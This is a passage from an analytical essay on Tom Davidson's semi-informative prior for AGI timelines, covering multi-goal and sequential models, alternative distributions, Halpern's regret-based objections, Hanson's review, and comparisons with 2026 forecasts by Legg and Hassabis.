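Making AGI depend on more things raises the forecast because the 25% stays fixed while most of the early decades' share of it moves to later years. The forecast also rises elsewhere in Davidson's range. With 100 goals, it goes from 1.5% to 2.9% starting from a single-goal probability of 1/1000, and from 12% to 15% starting from 1/50.

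In the last row, for 100 goals to have a 25% chance of all being met in a century, each must be almost certain to be met in that time. This takes a first-trial probability of about 42%, nearly as high as Laplace's. The 25% therefore applies to AGI as a set of a hundred easy problems, and someone who thinks AGI needs a hundred hard breakthroughs would not accept it.

### Steps in a fixed order

In the conjunctive model, researchers can work on every goal from the start, but in practice one result often depends on another. Davidson therefore also tried a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order and can finish at most one per trial. In this model, how long one step took gives no information about how hard the next will be.

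He found no neat formula for this version, so he ran simulations. The results resembled those of the conjunctive model but were more extreme, with success staying unlikely for longer and then, to compensate, becoming more likely. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes the single-goal model's after about 50 years. From then on the two differ by no more than a factor of about two, again provided that both models give the same chance of AGI in the first century.

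If each of two steps has a first-trial probability of about 1/75, an approximate hand calculation gives a 25% chance of finishing both within 100 years and a forecast of about 5.5% for 2036. Requiring the two goals to be achieved in order therefore barely changes the conjunctive model's forecast of 5.4%, although each step has to be somewhat easier to leave time for the other.

A model that requires a long enough chain of steps would keep the chance of AGI close to zero well past 2020. Davidson says he wouldn't endorse such a model because he doesn't think anyone in 1956 could reasonably have claimed that AGI needed too many steps to be finished by 2020.

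### Why the chance in the first century stays fixed

These models agree largely because they all keep the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. If you instead applied 1/300 to each of two goals, that chance would fall to 6% and the forecast for 2036 to 1.4%, a third of the single-goal figure.

Davidson holds the century figure fixed at 25% because he chose it by looking at how long past inventions took, and those inventions presumably also needed several things to go right. For example, the atomic bomb required both a theory of fission and an industrial method of separating uranium. The inventions' completion times already include that difficulty, so lowering the 25% because AGI has several parts would count it twice. His choice of 1/300 for the first-trial probability also allowed for AGI needing several breakthroughs. Readers who think it didn't allow enough would need to lower it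 before converting to a model with several goals.

This seems the right procedure, but the conversion is less reassuring than it looks, because it only redistributes the 25% over the century and doesn't test whether 25% was right. People who object to a constant chance per trial usually think AGI is a long project with many parts, and they may well doubt the 25% for the same reason.

The choice of a century also matters, because Davidson notes that holding the chance over 500 years fixed can lower the forecast instead of raising it. With a single goal at 1/300, that chance is 63%, and spreading it over 100 goals lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. Starting from 1/1000, the same change lowers the forecast from 1.5% to about 0.1%. But the chance of AGI in the first century would then have been only about 0.5%, far below the 3% he considers the least anyone should have given it.

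### How many goals remain

The other reason for the agreement is that the forecaster doesn't know how many goals researchers have already met. The forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't arrived, so at least one goal must remain.

In the example with two goals, if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, there was a 56% chance that exactly one goal remained and a 44% chance that both did. If one remained, the chance of meeting it by 2036 was 8.9%. If both remained, the chance of meeting both by then was 8.9% squared, or 0.8%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036, and all but about 0.3 percentage points of that comes from the case in which only one goal remained.

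Davidson describes the model as agnostic about how much work remains. More accurately, the forecaster guesses at progress using only the first-trial probabilities. That suits the isolated forecaster, but anyone who had followed AI research and was sure in 2020 that neither goal had been met would have to replace 5.4% with 0.8%. Likewise, if the goals must be met in order, someone who knew that researchers hadn't finished the first of the two would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 1%.

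Davidson gives a more striking example in an appendix. Suppose several independent goals remain after 64 years of effort, and give each of them Laplace's very optimistic prior. Each then has a 16/81 chance of being met by 2036, and you multiply:

| Goals known to be unmet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

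Three unmet goals are enough to bring even Laplace's forecast below 1%. The chance of AGI by 2120 falls much less, because a century leaves time to solve several hard problems.

These low figures depend on the strong assumption that the goals are independent. Davidson points out that the result would be the same if there had been 1,000 goals at the start and researchers had met 997 of them. Independence means those 997 successes are no evidence about the last three goals, though you would expect them to be. If solving one of the three remaining goals solved them all, the forecast would go back up to 20%. Real obstacles to AGI are probably partly linked, since a better general method of learning would help with many tasks at once. The forecast can differ by up to a factor of 25 depending on how closely they are linked.

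Davidson suggests that a low forecast could also, perhaps more plausibly, come from assuming that researchers have several goals left and have been working on them for only a few years. He didn't model this. By itself, a short record of failure raises the forecast, because it is weaker evidence that the goals are hard. With three goals, Laplace's prior and only five failed years, the chance of AGI within 16 years is 38%. The forecast is low only if each goal also looked hard at the outset. If each goal had a 1/100 chance of being achieved in the first year, the same calculation gives 0.2%.

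### Keeping the probabilities and dropping the trials

Davidson's last reply is that you can forget about trials altogether. Whatever you believe about *p*, what you end up with is a probability for each possible arrival date, as judged in 1956. If β is the number of virtual failures, or *N* − 1 with one virtual success, the probability that AGI first arrives in year *n* is

β / [(β + *n* − 1)(β + *n*)].

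Statisticians call this a beta-geometric distribution. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, β is 299. Adding up the yearly probabilities gives 17.6% for arrival by 2020, 3.5% for 2021 to 2036, and 78.9% for any later date. AGI had not arrived by 2020, so the forecast for arrival by 2036 is 3.5% divided by the remaining 82.4%, or 4.2%.

Anyone who accepts those three numbers gets the same forecast, even if they think the story about trials is nonsense. The remaining questions are whether the distribution has a reasonable shape and whether another reasonable shape would give a very different forecast. Comparing the distribution with a few standard alternatives helps answer both.

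Fallenstein and Mennen favoured the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail. If AGI hasn't arrived after *T* years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived by year *x* is (*T*/*x*)ᵅ, where α controls how quickly the tail thins. With α = 1, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 1 − 64/80, or 20%, the same as in Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule.

Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure equals the chance in the next 30 after 30 years of failure. Davidson thinks this sounds reasonable except at the beginning, where it implies the same chance of success in the second year after one failed year, which is 50% when α = 1. This repeats Laplace's mistake of treating past failure as the only reason for doubt.

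Davidson's own distributions eventually turn into Pareto distributions, with α equal to the number of virtual successes, once the failures matter far more than the starting probability. With Laplace's prior, the match was already very good by 1970, but with a starting probability of 1/300 it would take thousands of years. He considers that acceptable because, after such a long run of failures, those failures really would be the main reason for doubt.

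In a geometric model, you know the yearly chance of AGI exactly and never revise it. Davidson's framework approaches this model as the number of virtual successes grows without limit. Davidson rejects it because a yearly chance of 1/300 would still be 1/300 after 10,000 years of failed effort.

A normal distribution has such thin tails that, once its peak has passed, each further year of failure makes success in the next year more likely. Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with this point. He says nobody should be growing more confident of success in the next year after 500 years of failure.

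A uniform distribution gives every year between two dates the same probability. The framework can't produce this distribution, because the probability it gives each successive year always declines. With one virtual success, the probability for a single year has fallen to a quarter of its initial value by the time the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

### Why the framework can't use an end-point

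A uniform distribution makes sense only if you have an end-point, meaning a date or an amount of effort by which you are confident AGI will exist. Otherwise the distribution's last year is arbitrary, and your probability drops to zero after it for no reason. But if you do have an end-point, Davidson's framework handles it badly.

Suppose someone in 1956 was 90% sure that AGI would arrive within 100 years. With one virtual success, *N* − 1 must then be about 11, so the same person would have to give AGI roughly even odds of arriving by the end of 1967. This is because the distribution has a long tail, which always leaves a good deal of probability for very late dates. The only way to reduce that probability to 10% is to concentrate the rest in the early years.

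Davidson makes the same point with computing power, treating each factor of ten as one trial. If AGI is impossible below 10²⁰ FLOP and you are 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ will be enough, the framework gives a 57% chance of AGI by 10²³ FLOP and 80% by 10²⁹. Raising your confidence in 10⁴⁰ from 90% to 95% increases the chance of AGI in the first factor of ten from 31% to 49%, though Davidson says it more than doubles. Being slightly surer that 10⁴⁰ FLOP is enough should not make AGI so much more likely at the start of the range.

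For such cases Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution, like the one among his compute estimates, or perhaps a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the required effort follows a bell curve. The choice of distribution can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose AGI hadn't arrived by 2020, and consider the person who was 90% sure of it by 2056. Davidson's framework gives an 18% chance of AGI by 2036. If the 90% is instead spread evenly over the century to 2056, the chance is 34%, because only 36 years remain before the end-point. Whether the framework is suitable therefore depends partly on whether you believe in an end-point. Davidson doesn't think the isolated forecaster has one for calendar years, and it is hard to see where it would come from.

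### Would another shape change the forecast by a factor of two?

Davidson suspects that no reasonable alternative would change the forecast for 2036 by as much as a factor of two, as long as it kept the same views about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure, and how fast the inputs will grow. He calls his detailed argument for this "weak" and "inconclusive". It is possible to check the claim for some common shapes. In this recalculation, each has a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years:

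| Shape | Chance of AGI by 2036, given failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|
| Log-normal, standard deviation a factor of ten | 3.4% |
| Beta-geometric, half a virtual success | 3.9% |
| Beta-geometric, one virtual success | 4.2% |
| Geometric | 4.5% |
| The 25% spread evenly over the century | 4.8% |
| Two independent goals, both needed | 5.4% |
| Log-normal, standard deviation a factor of three | 5.8% |
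| Yearly probability rising steadily from zero | 6.4% |
| Log-normal, standard deviation a factor of two | 7.3% |

All of these are within a factor of two of 4.2%, so the claim holds up well here. An even spread over the century puts 4 of the 25 percentage points in the 16 years after 2020. Doubling Davidson's forecast would require putting 7 or 8 points there, and halving it would require about 2 or fewer. A smooth curve that covers the whole century will rarely do either. Davidson allows for one exception, a distribution that treats 2020 to 2036 as especially likely or unlikely, but argues that nobody could have justified that in 1956.

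The table also shows that 4.2% is probably too low, because most of the shapes that avoid a high chance in 1957 give a higher figure. So if you accept the 25%, the unrealistic early years are a reason to raise the forecast slightly, perhaps to 5% or 6%, although people who make this objection usually want to lower it.

The claim is much less secure if you fix the first-year probability instead of the century figure, as Davidson does in part of his argument. He asks what would happen if the probability of arrival never declined from year to year. For a first-year probability of 1/100, his table gives a 16% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 8.9% in his framework. For 1/300, it gives 5.3%, compared with 4.2%. He concludes that a slower decline would make little difference. But the 16% and 5.3% figures aren't adjusted for AGI not having arrived by 2020. At 1/100 a year, 64% of the probability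 would fall before then, so the adjusted chance of AGI by 2036 would be 16/36, or 44%. At 1/300, it would be 6.8%.

The 44% is five times his own estimate, well outside the factor of two. The comparison isn't very fair, because a constant 1/100 a year makes AGI certain within a century, whereas his framework makes it only 50% likely. Spreading that 50% evenly over the century gives a forecast of 12%, which is again within a factor of two of his estimate. This suggests that the first-year probability doesn't transfer well between models, and that anyone trying a different distribution should start by judging how likely AGI is within the first few decades or the first century.

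Davidson lists eleven other distributions that looked promising on "a very quick inspection" but that he thinks his framework can't approximate. They include the log-normal, which does reasonably well in the table above. But at least two of the eleven already belong to his framework. The Lomax distribution can exactly match, at every whole year, his version with one virtual success, and the Yule–Simon distribution is the beta-geometric distribution with one virtual failure.

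He would prefer better models of how a project unfolds, such as ones with an uncertain number of steps, or with several routes to AGI, any one of which would be enough. The simplest version of the second idea changes little. Two independent routes behave almost exactly like one goal with two virtual successes, and if the chance of AGI in the first century is kept at 25%, the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.4%.

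## What Joseph Halpern and Robin Hanson contested

Halpern objected to giving a single probability at all, so a better distribution would not have satisfied him. The draft he reviewed gave a central estimate of 7% for the probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 17%. He called the draft the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, and he thought 7% was probably as reasonable as any other single number. But he wouldn't have bet money on it, and he didn't find the probability very interesting in itself. People want to know how likely AGI is so that they can decide what to do, and he thought the draft's big gap was that it ignored those decisions.

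### Two coins

Halpern compares two coins, one that you know is fair and one whose bias you don't know. By symmetry, you would give heads a probability of 1/2 for either coin, so that number doesn't show how much better you understand the fair one. Halpern thinks the same thing happens when Davidson uses a hyperprior to merge several update rules into one forecast, because the merged figure doesn't show how far apart the rules' forecasts were.

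Davidson's framework can distinguish the coins if you look beyond the next toss. With Laplace's uniform prior for the unknown coin, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1/11, compared with 1/1024 for the fair coin. After ten heads, the probability of an eleventh is 11/12 for the unknown coin and still 1/2 for the fair one. The number of virtual successes represents this kind of difference.

But AGI will first arrive only once, and people have to decide whether to prepare for it before they know when. For that decision, the forecast is like the probability for the next toss. Davidson's central estimate of 8% averages forecasts from different rules, which range from 0% to 16%. Someone with excellent data showing that the chance was 8% would report the same number. Halpern would keep the rules separate and give each a weight. Like Davidson, he would revise the weights as evidence came in, but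 he would not average the forecasts before making a decision.

### Choosing by regret

The usual way to decide under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. You assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and choose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Halpern prefers a rule that he and Samantha Leung described in a 2015 paper, *Weighted sets of probabilities and minimax weighted expected regret*.

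Your regret for an option is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff you could have had, given how things turned out. If you carry an umbrella and it stays dry, your regret is the small nuisance of having carried it. You don't know beforehand how things will turn out, so for each probability distribution you consider reasonable, you calculate the average regret of each option. You multiply that average by the distribution's weight and note the largest result for each option. Then you choose the option whose largest result is smallest. In symbols, if distribution *i* has weight *wᵢ* and option *a* has expected regret *Rᵢ*(*a*) under it, you choose the *a* that minimises

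max over *i* of *wᵢ* × *Rᵢ*(*a*).

Davidson replied to the review with an example about whether to invest in AI safety research:

| | Payoff if AGI is near | Payoff if AGI is far away | Regret if AGI is near | Regret if AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose you give equal weight to five views. On the first four AGI is certainly far away, and on the fifth it is certainly near. Investing has an expected utility of 3/5 and not investing has an expected utility of 1, so maximising expected utility means not investing. Under Halpern's rule, investing is better, because the worst regret from investing is 1, on the first four views, while the worst regret from not investing is 2, on the fifth.

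The two rules disagree because Halpern's treats the worst view separately, not just because it uses regret. If you first merged the five views into a 20% chance that AGI is near, the expected regret would be 4/5 for investing and 2/5 for not investing, and you would again keep your money. With a single probability distribution, minimising expected regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility, so Halpern can say that his rule becomes expected utility maximisation as the evidence settles which distribution is right.

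It could take a very long time for evidence to clearly favor one of Davidson's low, central and high sets of inputs for AGI. The three sets started with equal weights, and 64 years of failure to develop AGI moved those weights only to 40%, 32% and 29%, respectively.

### What the regret rule costs

Davidson's example depends on counting the four pessimistic views separately. They all make the same forecast, so you could treat them as one view with four times the weight of the fifth. If you scale the weights so that the larger is 1, the view that AGI is near has a weight of 1/4. The weighted regret from not investing is then 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, compared with 1 for investing, so under Halpern's rule you shouldn't invest. Merging the views doesn't change expected utility. If Halpern replied that his weights aren't probabilities and shouldn't be added up, it wouldn't matter whether four views or four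 hundred put AGI far away, which seems strange.

Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose you could put the money into a long-term project that pays 3 if AGI is far away but loses 10 if it is near. Nobody using either rule would choose this project, but adding it raises the best available payoff when AGI is far away from 1 to 3. The regret in that case rises to 3 for investing in safety and 2 for not investing, and these are now the worst regrets for the two options. Someone who was going to invest in order to minimize their worst regret should therefore decide not to, even though they would never choose the new project.

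Because of these two problems, a forecaster who follows Halpern has to think carefully about how to divide opinions into separate views and which options to include. But neither problem shows that expected utility is the better rule. Many people would rather bet on the fair coin than on the unknown one, and expected utility gives them no reason to.

### The same choice with Davidson's forecasts

The two rules also differ more in Davidson's example than they would with his actual forecasts, because each of the example's five views is certain about when AGI will arrive. None of his update rules is nearly so confident that AGI is near. The recalculation below applies both decision rules to his low, central and high estimates, using their weights after the failures up to 2020.

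Suppose that preparing for AGI loses 1 unit of utility if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036 and gains a net *G* units if it does. The merged forecast is an 8% chance that AGI arrives by then. Preparing therefore maximises expected utility if 0.08 × *G* is more than 0.92, or *G* is more than 11.5.

Weighted regret scales the weights so that the low set has a weight of 1, which gives the high set a weight of 0.72. If you prepare, your worst weighted regret is 0.987, from the low set, which gives AGI a 98.7% chance of not arriving by 2036. If you don't prepare, it is 0.72 × 0.179 × *G*, or about 0.129 × *G*, from the high set. By this rule, you should prepare if *G* is more than about 7.7.

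So the rules lead to different decisions only when the gain from preparing is between roughly 8 and 11 times the cost. In this simple choice, switching to Halpern's rule has the same effect as maximising expected utility with a forecast of about 12% instead of 8%. Many of the disagreements about inputs would change the forecast by more than that. In Davidson's example *G* is only 2, and with these forecasts both rules would lead to not investing.

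The central estimate does not affect the regret calculation. If Davidson had set it at 0%, the threshold for *G* would have stayed at 7.7, while the merged forecast would have dropped to 5.6%. A cautious rule is supposed to work this way, since it guards against the largest regret that any of the views could produce. But it gives the most influence to the two ends of the range, which Davidson considers rather extreme.

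### Whether the objection affects the forecast

Davidson agreed that merging the rules was a significant choice, appropriate only for people who want to maximise expected utility. He did it anyway because he wanted to begin with the simplest and most standard version of the analysis. Comparing decision rules would also have required a much more ambitious report, with a list of possible actions and the value of each if AGI arrived at various dates. He thought it would be exciting for someone to do that work.

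This seems a fair answer. The recalculation above needed a value for *G*, which can't be worked out from past inventions or research effort. Halpern's objection also applies to the last step, which combines several forecasts into one, so it doesn't change the first-trial probability, the start date or the forecast from any single update rule. A reader who rejects the combined forecast can still use the separate forecasts and weights, which Davidson publishes.

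Halpern pointed out that Davidson never says how confident he is in his range, and asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on it. Davidson attaches no weights to the low and high ends, so the equal starting weights in the recalculation are an assumption, and other weights would change the result. If the high set started with half the weight of the low one, for example, preparing would have to yield benefits worth about 15 times its cost to be justified under Halpern's rule.

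People can bet on whether AGI will exist by the end of 2036, but nobody could settle a bet on the range of probabilities itself, because AGI will either exist by then or not. A ticket might pay $100 if it does. Someone who accepts 8% as their probability should buy the ticket at any price below $8 and sell it at any price above that. Someone who accepts only that the probability is between 1% and 18% might buy below $1, sell above $18 and refuse every price in between. The gap between $1 and $18 measures doubt that the single number leaves out.

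Davidson didn't directly answer the question about betting. He had a good reason not to bet at 8%, because anyone who had followed the field could take advantage of a bettor who hadn't.

### Factors that nobody listed

Halpern's other objections do affect the forecast. He suspected that Davidson had found more relevant factors the longer he thought about the question, starting with calendar time and then adding research effort and computing power. Halpern expected that ten smart people working on it together would find more. He couldn't name an obvious omission, but he was willing to bet that there were some, and he wanted the model to allow for these "unknown unknowns", a phrase he borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld.

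One simple way to account for a rule that nobody has thought of is to reserve some weight for it. Suppose you gave it 20% of the weight in 2020. A forecast of 0% from that rule would lower the central estimate from 7.4% to 5.9%, and a forecast of 30% would raise it to about 12%. You don't know which forecast is closer to the truth, so the main effect is to make you less sure of the estimate. Davidson accepted the point and said that readers should treat his results as one perspective on when AGI will arrive, not a comprehensive analysis.

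Halpern also thought the report paid too little attention to events that could change the chance of success. A government that opposed AI research might come to power. Or one country might seem to have made a major breakthrough, and another might attack it to avoid losing the race.

The framework can handle a hostile government fairly easily, because a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is working on the problem. A ban on AI research would have to be both likely and long to lower the forecast much. If governments stopped all AI research for eight of the 16 years after 2020, the calendar-year forecast would drop from 4.2% to 2.2%, but a 10% chance of such a halt would lower it only to 4.0%.

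The attack is harder to model because it would happen only if the research was going well. In a simple version, a rival would, in one case out of ten, destroy a project that was about to succeed and delay AGI past 2036. The forecast would then fall by a tenth, from 8% to about 7%. Both of Halpern's examples make AGI less likely by 2036, but other events can make it more likely, such as AI systems taking over part of the research.

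Halpern cared most about breakthroughs that have to happen in sequence. If AGI needs three of them, he wrote, you have to recalculate the inputs after each one. Suppose each breakthrough has a first-trial probability of 1/60 once researchers can start on it. If they made the second in 2000 and were still working on the third in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(59 + 20 + 16), or 17%. If they were still looking for the first in 2020, after 64 years of trying, the chance is about 0.1%. Davidson's sequential models treat the number of remaining steps as unknown, which suits the isolated forecaster, but a real decision-maker would want to find out how many remain.

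### Other places to look for evidence

Halpern suggested that Davidson compare his work with attempts to estimate how likely disasters are, such as the Doomsday Clock, and with philosophers' arguments about how long the universe, or our part of it, will last. Neither comparison seems likely to improve the forecast much. The people who set the Doomsday Clock rely on their own judgement and don't produce a probability. Arguments that use only how long something has lasted lead back to Laplace's rule and its 20% estimate.

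His suggestion about economists seems more useful, because some of them have used other families of priors to study how likely breakthroughs are. He also thought the data on mathematical conjectures deserved more attention. Solving a conjecture may have little to do with building AGI, but the data could still show how often breakthroughs of some kind happen. He warned, though, that this rate depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Even relying on the conjectures alone would raise the calendar-year forecast only from 4% to 6%.

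One of Halpern's questions led Davidson to rewrite part of the report. Davidson had written in the draft that an unrealistic model of trials wouldn't matter as long as the resulting distributions were "adequate", and Halpern asked how anyone could tell. Davidson answered with the factor-of-two claim discussed earlier, which is clearer and which others can test.

### Hanson on scattered assumptions

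In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) writes that the abstract and introduction of an ideal mathematical paper make its assumptions and conclusions clear, so a reader who trusts the authors not to make mistakes can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, he says, the key assumptions are scattered throughout, and readers have to dig for them. He presumably thought Davidson's draft was one of these.

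The published report partly fits this description. Its executive summary explains the four inputs and gives the weights on calendar years, research effort and compute. But Davidson says he often discusses objections and technical subtleties in footnotes to keep the main text readable, and some of the assumptions that matter most are far from the summary. According to the summary, compute has 30% of the initial weight in the central estimate, but only an appendix shows how he divides that 30% among the exchange rate, the lifetime anchor and the evolutionary anchor. The central estimate would have been 5.8% if he had put all of it on the exchange rate, and 8.6% if he had put it all on the evolutionary anchor.

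The summary's main table is also misleading about the start date. It lists the central estimate as placing 15% of its weight on a start in 2000, but that 15% belongs to the evolutionary anchor, whose count starts at a level of training compute rather than in a particular year.

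## What the prior leaves out, and how it compares with forecasts in 2026

Davidson lists the kinds of evidence that his forecast is supposed to ignore:

- the achievements and methods of AI research, including comparisons between AI systems and people and any attempt to extrapolate progress;
- estimates of how far researchers have already come towards AGI;
- estimates of how much computation AGI will need;
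- comparisons between the design of AI systems and that of the brain;
- AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive;
- physical limits and theorems from computer science.

This rule is strict. In early 2021, it didn't allow even the modest inference that the best systems were still some way short of AGI, so it wouldn't arrive before 2023.

The two biological anchors break this rule. Davidson defends them by saying that people could naturally have made these assumptions in 1956, before anyone had data on how much computation particular tasks need. A forecaster in 1956 might well have compared computers with brains, but the defence is weaker for the figures of 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, which rest on work that Davidson's colleagues did around 2020. The two anchors supply almost half of the central forecast of 8%. Dropping them and sharing their weight among the other rules lowers it to 5%.

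His use of OpenAI's finding about image recognition also breaks the rule but matters much less, because the update rule that depends on it has only 5% of the initial weight. He also accepts experts' judgement that AGI may be possible within decades but sets aside their dates, although he takes that judgement from a survey that asked them for dates.

### When such a prior is worth having

Davidson distinguishes between when the framework applies and when it is useful. It applies when you are deeply unsure how hard something is, and the evidence you are allowed to consider doesn't suggest a particular duration or a latest possible date. Frontier research often fits. He thinks some political questions might too, such as when the United States will stop being the strongest power. The next British election doesn't fit because it has a deadline. A project that closely resembles many earlier ones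 doesn't fit either, if those all took about the same time.

Even where the framework applies, better evidence can make it unnecessary. For example, a forecaster doesn't need a prior over release dates for the next iPhone if Apple has already announced the date. More often, forecasters can measure how much of the necessary progress has been made and how fast it is continuing. That works for the number of transistors on a chip, which has risen at a fairly steady rate for decades. An event may also have clear precursors. We would see signs of a large settlement on Mars long before it existed, so a forecaster could more usefully apply the framework to the date when those signs appear.

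AI in 2026 only partly meets the first of these conditions. Epoch AI's capability index shows a rate of progress, but nobody knows what score would correspond to AGI, so we can't work out how much progress remains. The case for precursors is stronger. In 2021 Davidson named four tasks on which AI systems were not close to matching people: being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. AI systems now do part of the research. By his criteria, there is more reason to look beyond the prior today than when he published it.

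He also outlined how other evidence available in 2021 should change the forecast. The limits of AI systems at the time were a reason to lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, by an amount that depended on how far from AGI they seemed and how quickly and steadily the gap was closing. Surveys of researchers and Cotra's work on training compute were reasons to raise the probability for the coming decades. The evidence from economic history was mixed. American income per head had grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which counts against a sudden change, but several models fitted to much longer records of world output predicted that growth would speed up this century.

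### The forecast at the end of 2026

The correction for the near term is easy to make. If you were confident in 2021 that AGI would not arrive before 2026, you could treat the years through 2025 as failures you had already seen. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 then falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. In his companion piece, Davidson reports that ruling out AGI through 2028 roughly halves the original figure. (Reworking the central case with inputs that grow steadily gives 5.0% for the first correction and 3.6% for the second.)

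Most of those years have now passed. Assume that AGI, as Davidson defines it, does not exist at the end of 2026. For the calendar-year rule, there are now 70 failures and ten years left, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6%.

The original calculation was 16/379. Six years have since moved from the future to the past, which leaves the denominator unchanged, so the forecast has fallen only because fewer years remain. Moving the deadline to 2042 restores the 16-year window and gives 16/385, which is again 4.2%, because six more failures barely change an estimate that started at 1/300.

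The figure falls despite six years of great improvement in AI because the isolated forecaster learns only what went into the research and whether AGI exists. Under the calendar-year rule, a year in which AI systems learned to do half of all office work would count as one failure, the same as a year in which nothing improved.

The compute rules do reflect one part of what happened, the growth of training runs. The next table shows a recalculation with Davidson's central inputs and weights, updated for the lack of AGI through 2026. It assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing by 11% a year and that the largest training run grows fivefold a year through 2030, then by 49% a year.

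| Rule | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Research effort | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 2.6% | 7.5% | 13% |
| All rules combined | 0.8% | 2.4% | 5.1% |

If compute had followed the path Davidson expected, the combined figure for 2036 would be 4.5%. Compute's departure from that path, the main surprise in the inputs since 2020, has added about half a percentage point.

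### A forecast used as an argument

Six months after the report came out, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), gave his own overall view, based on several technical reports. Open Philanthropy had produced many of them to inform its grants aimed at the long-term future. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Here are three of the sources he drew on:

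| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The rows don't all describe the same event, and Karnofsky says he simplified by treating them together. Still, his conclusions for 2060 and 2100 are close to the first two rows and far from the third. Weighting the three sources equally would give just under 40% for 2060, so he must have given the prior much less than a third of the weight.

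Karnofsky used Davidson's report as an argument about the burden of proof, not as a probability estimate. His summary lists the survey and the biological anchors as probability estimates and puts the report in a separate group. He had already devoted an essay, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), to the burden of proof. Many people feel that a claim about AI transforming the world within decades is so extraordinary that it needs overwhelming evidence. Karnofsky took from Davidson's report that the history of AI is short and investment is growing fast, so we shouldn't be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon. He was blunter in an email of March 2022, printed in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), where he described this prior and similar arguments as "basically about rebutting" the idea of a giant burden of proof.

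Bayes' rule shows how much the starting probability matters. Someone who starts at 8% reaches even odds after seeing evidence that is about 12 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't, while someone who starts at one in a million needs evidence that is a million times as likely. The difference between starting at 4% and starting at 15% matters little here, so the report can serve the purpose Karnofsky gave it even if its central estimate is off by a factor of two.

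*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check, found his forecasts reasonable in light of the technical reports. It tested whether he summarised the reports fairly, so the reports themselves could still be wrong.

Epoch AI compared Davidson's model with several others in January 2023 and rated it the best of those that take an outside view. The median arrival date under the prior was after 2100, compared with 2052 for Cotra's biological anchors and 2043 for Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Epoch AI's earlier guide said the prior gave a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044, roughly the date by which Samotsvety thought AGI as likely as not. Epoch AI noticed that forecasts based on judgement tended to agree with models based on how AI works. The forecasters had apparently moved a long way from any outside view they started with.

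Some people in AI safety nevertheless complained that funders relied on the prior too much. They complained partly that funders expected AGI to take two or three times as long as the typical safety researcher did. They also argued that the prior had already failed, because it did not indicate that AI would soon pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The claim about funders' expectations was presented as a guess, and Karnofsky's published figures are evidence against it in his case.

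The second part points to a real weakness in Davidson's method. Passing a conversation test is easier than building AGI, so its first-trial probability should be higher, but as with chess, the method doesn't determine how much higher. Without that number, we can't tell whether success in the early 2020s should have been a surprise, so that success is poor evidence for or against his AGI forecast.

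### What people forecast now

The gap between the prior and current forecasts has grown much wider. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Davidson's combined rules give AGI a 0.8% chance over nearly the same period.

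Part of that difference comes from the definitions of AGI. Legg has used "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Davidson's standard is higher and includes cost. A system that matched a typical person on most tasks could meet Legg's standard but fail Davidson's if it fell short of a good specialist or cost more than the specialist's salary. The 65% is therefore an upper limit on the probability that Legg's view implies for AGI in Davidson's sense, and that probability could be much lower.

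Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, uses a definition that is harder to meet. *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, says he expects AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and one test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His definition requires at least as much ability as Davidson's, though it doesn't mention cost. Hassabis didn't give a probability, but if he meant at least a 50% chance by the end of 2029, the comparable figure from the prior is 2.4%.

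Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, which gives them better information than most people and a reason to sound optimistic. Karnofsky warned in 2021 against relying only on such people, comparing it to asking solar energy firms or oil companies to forecast climate change.

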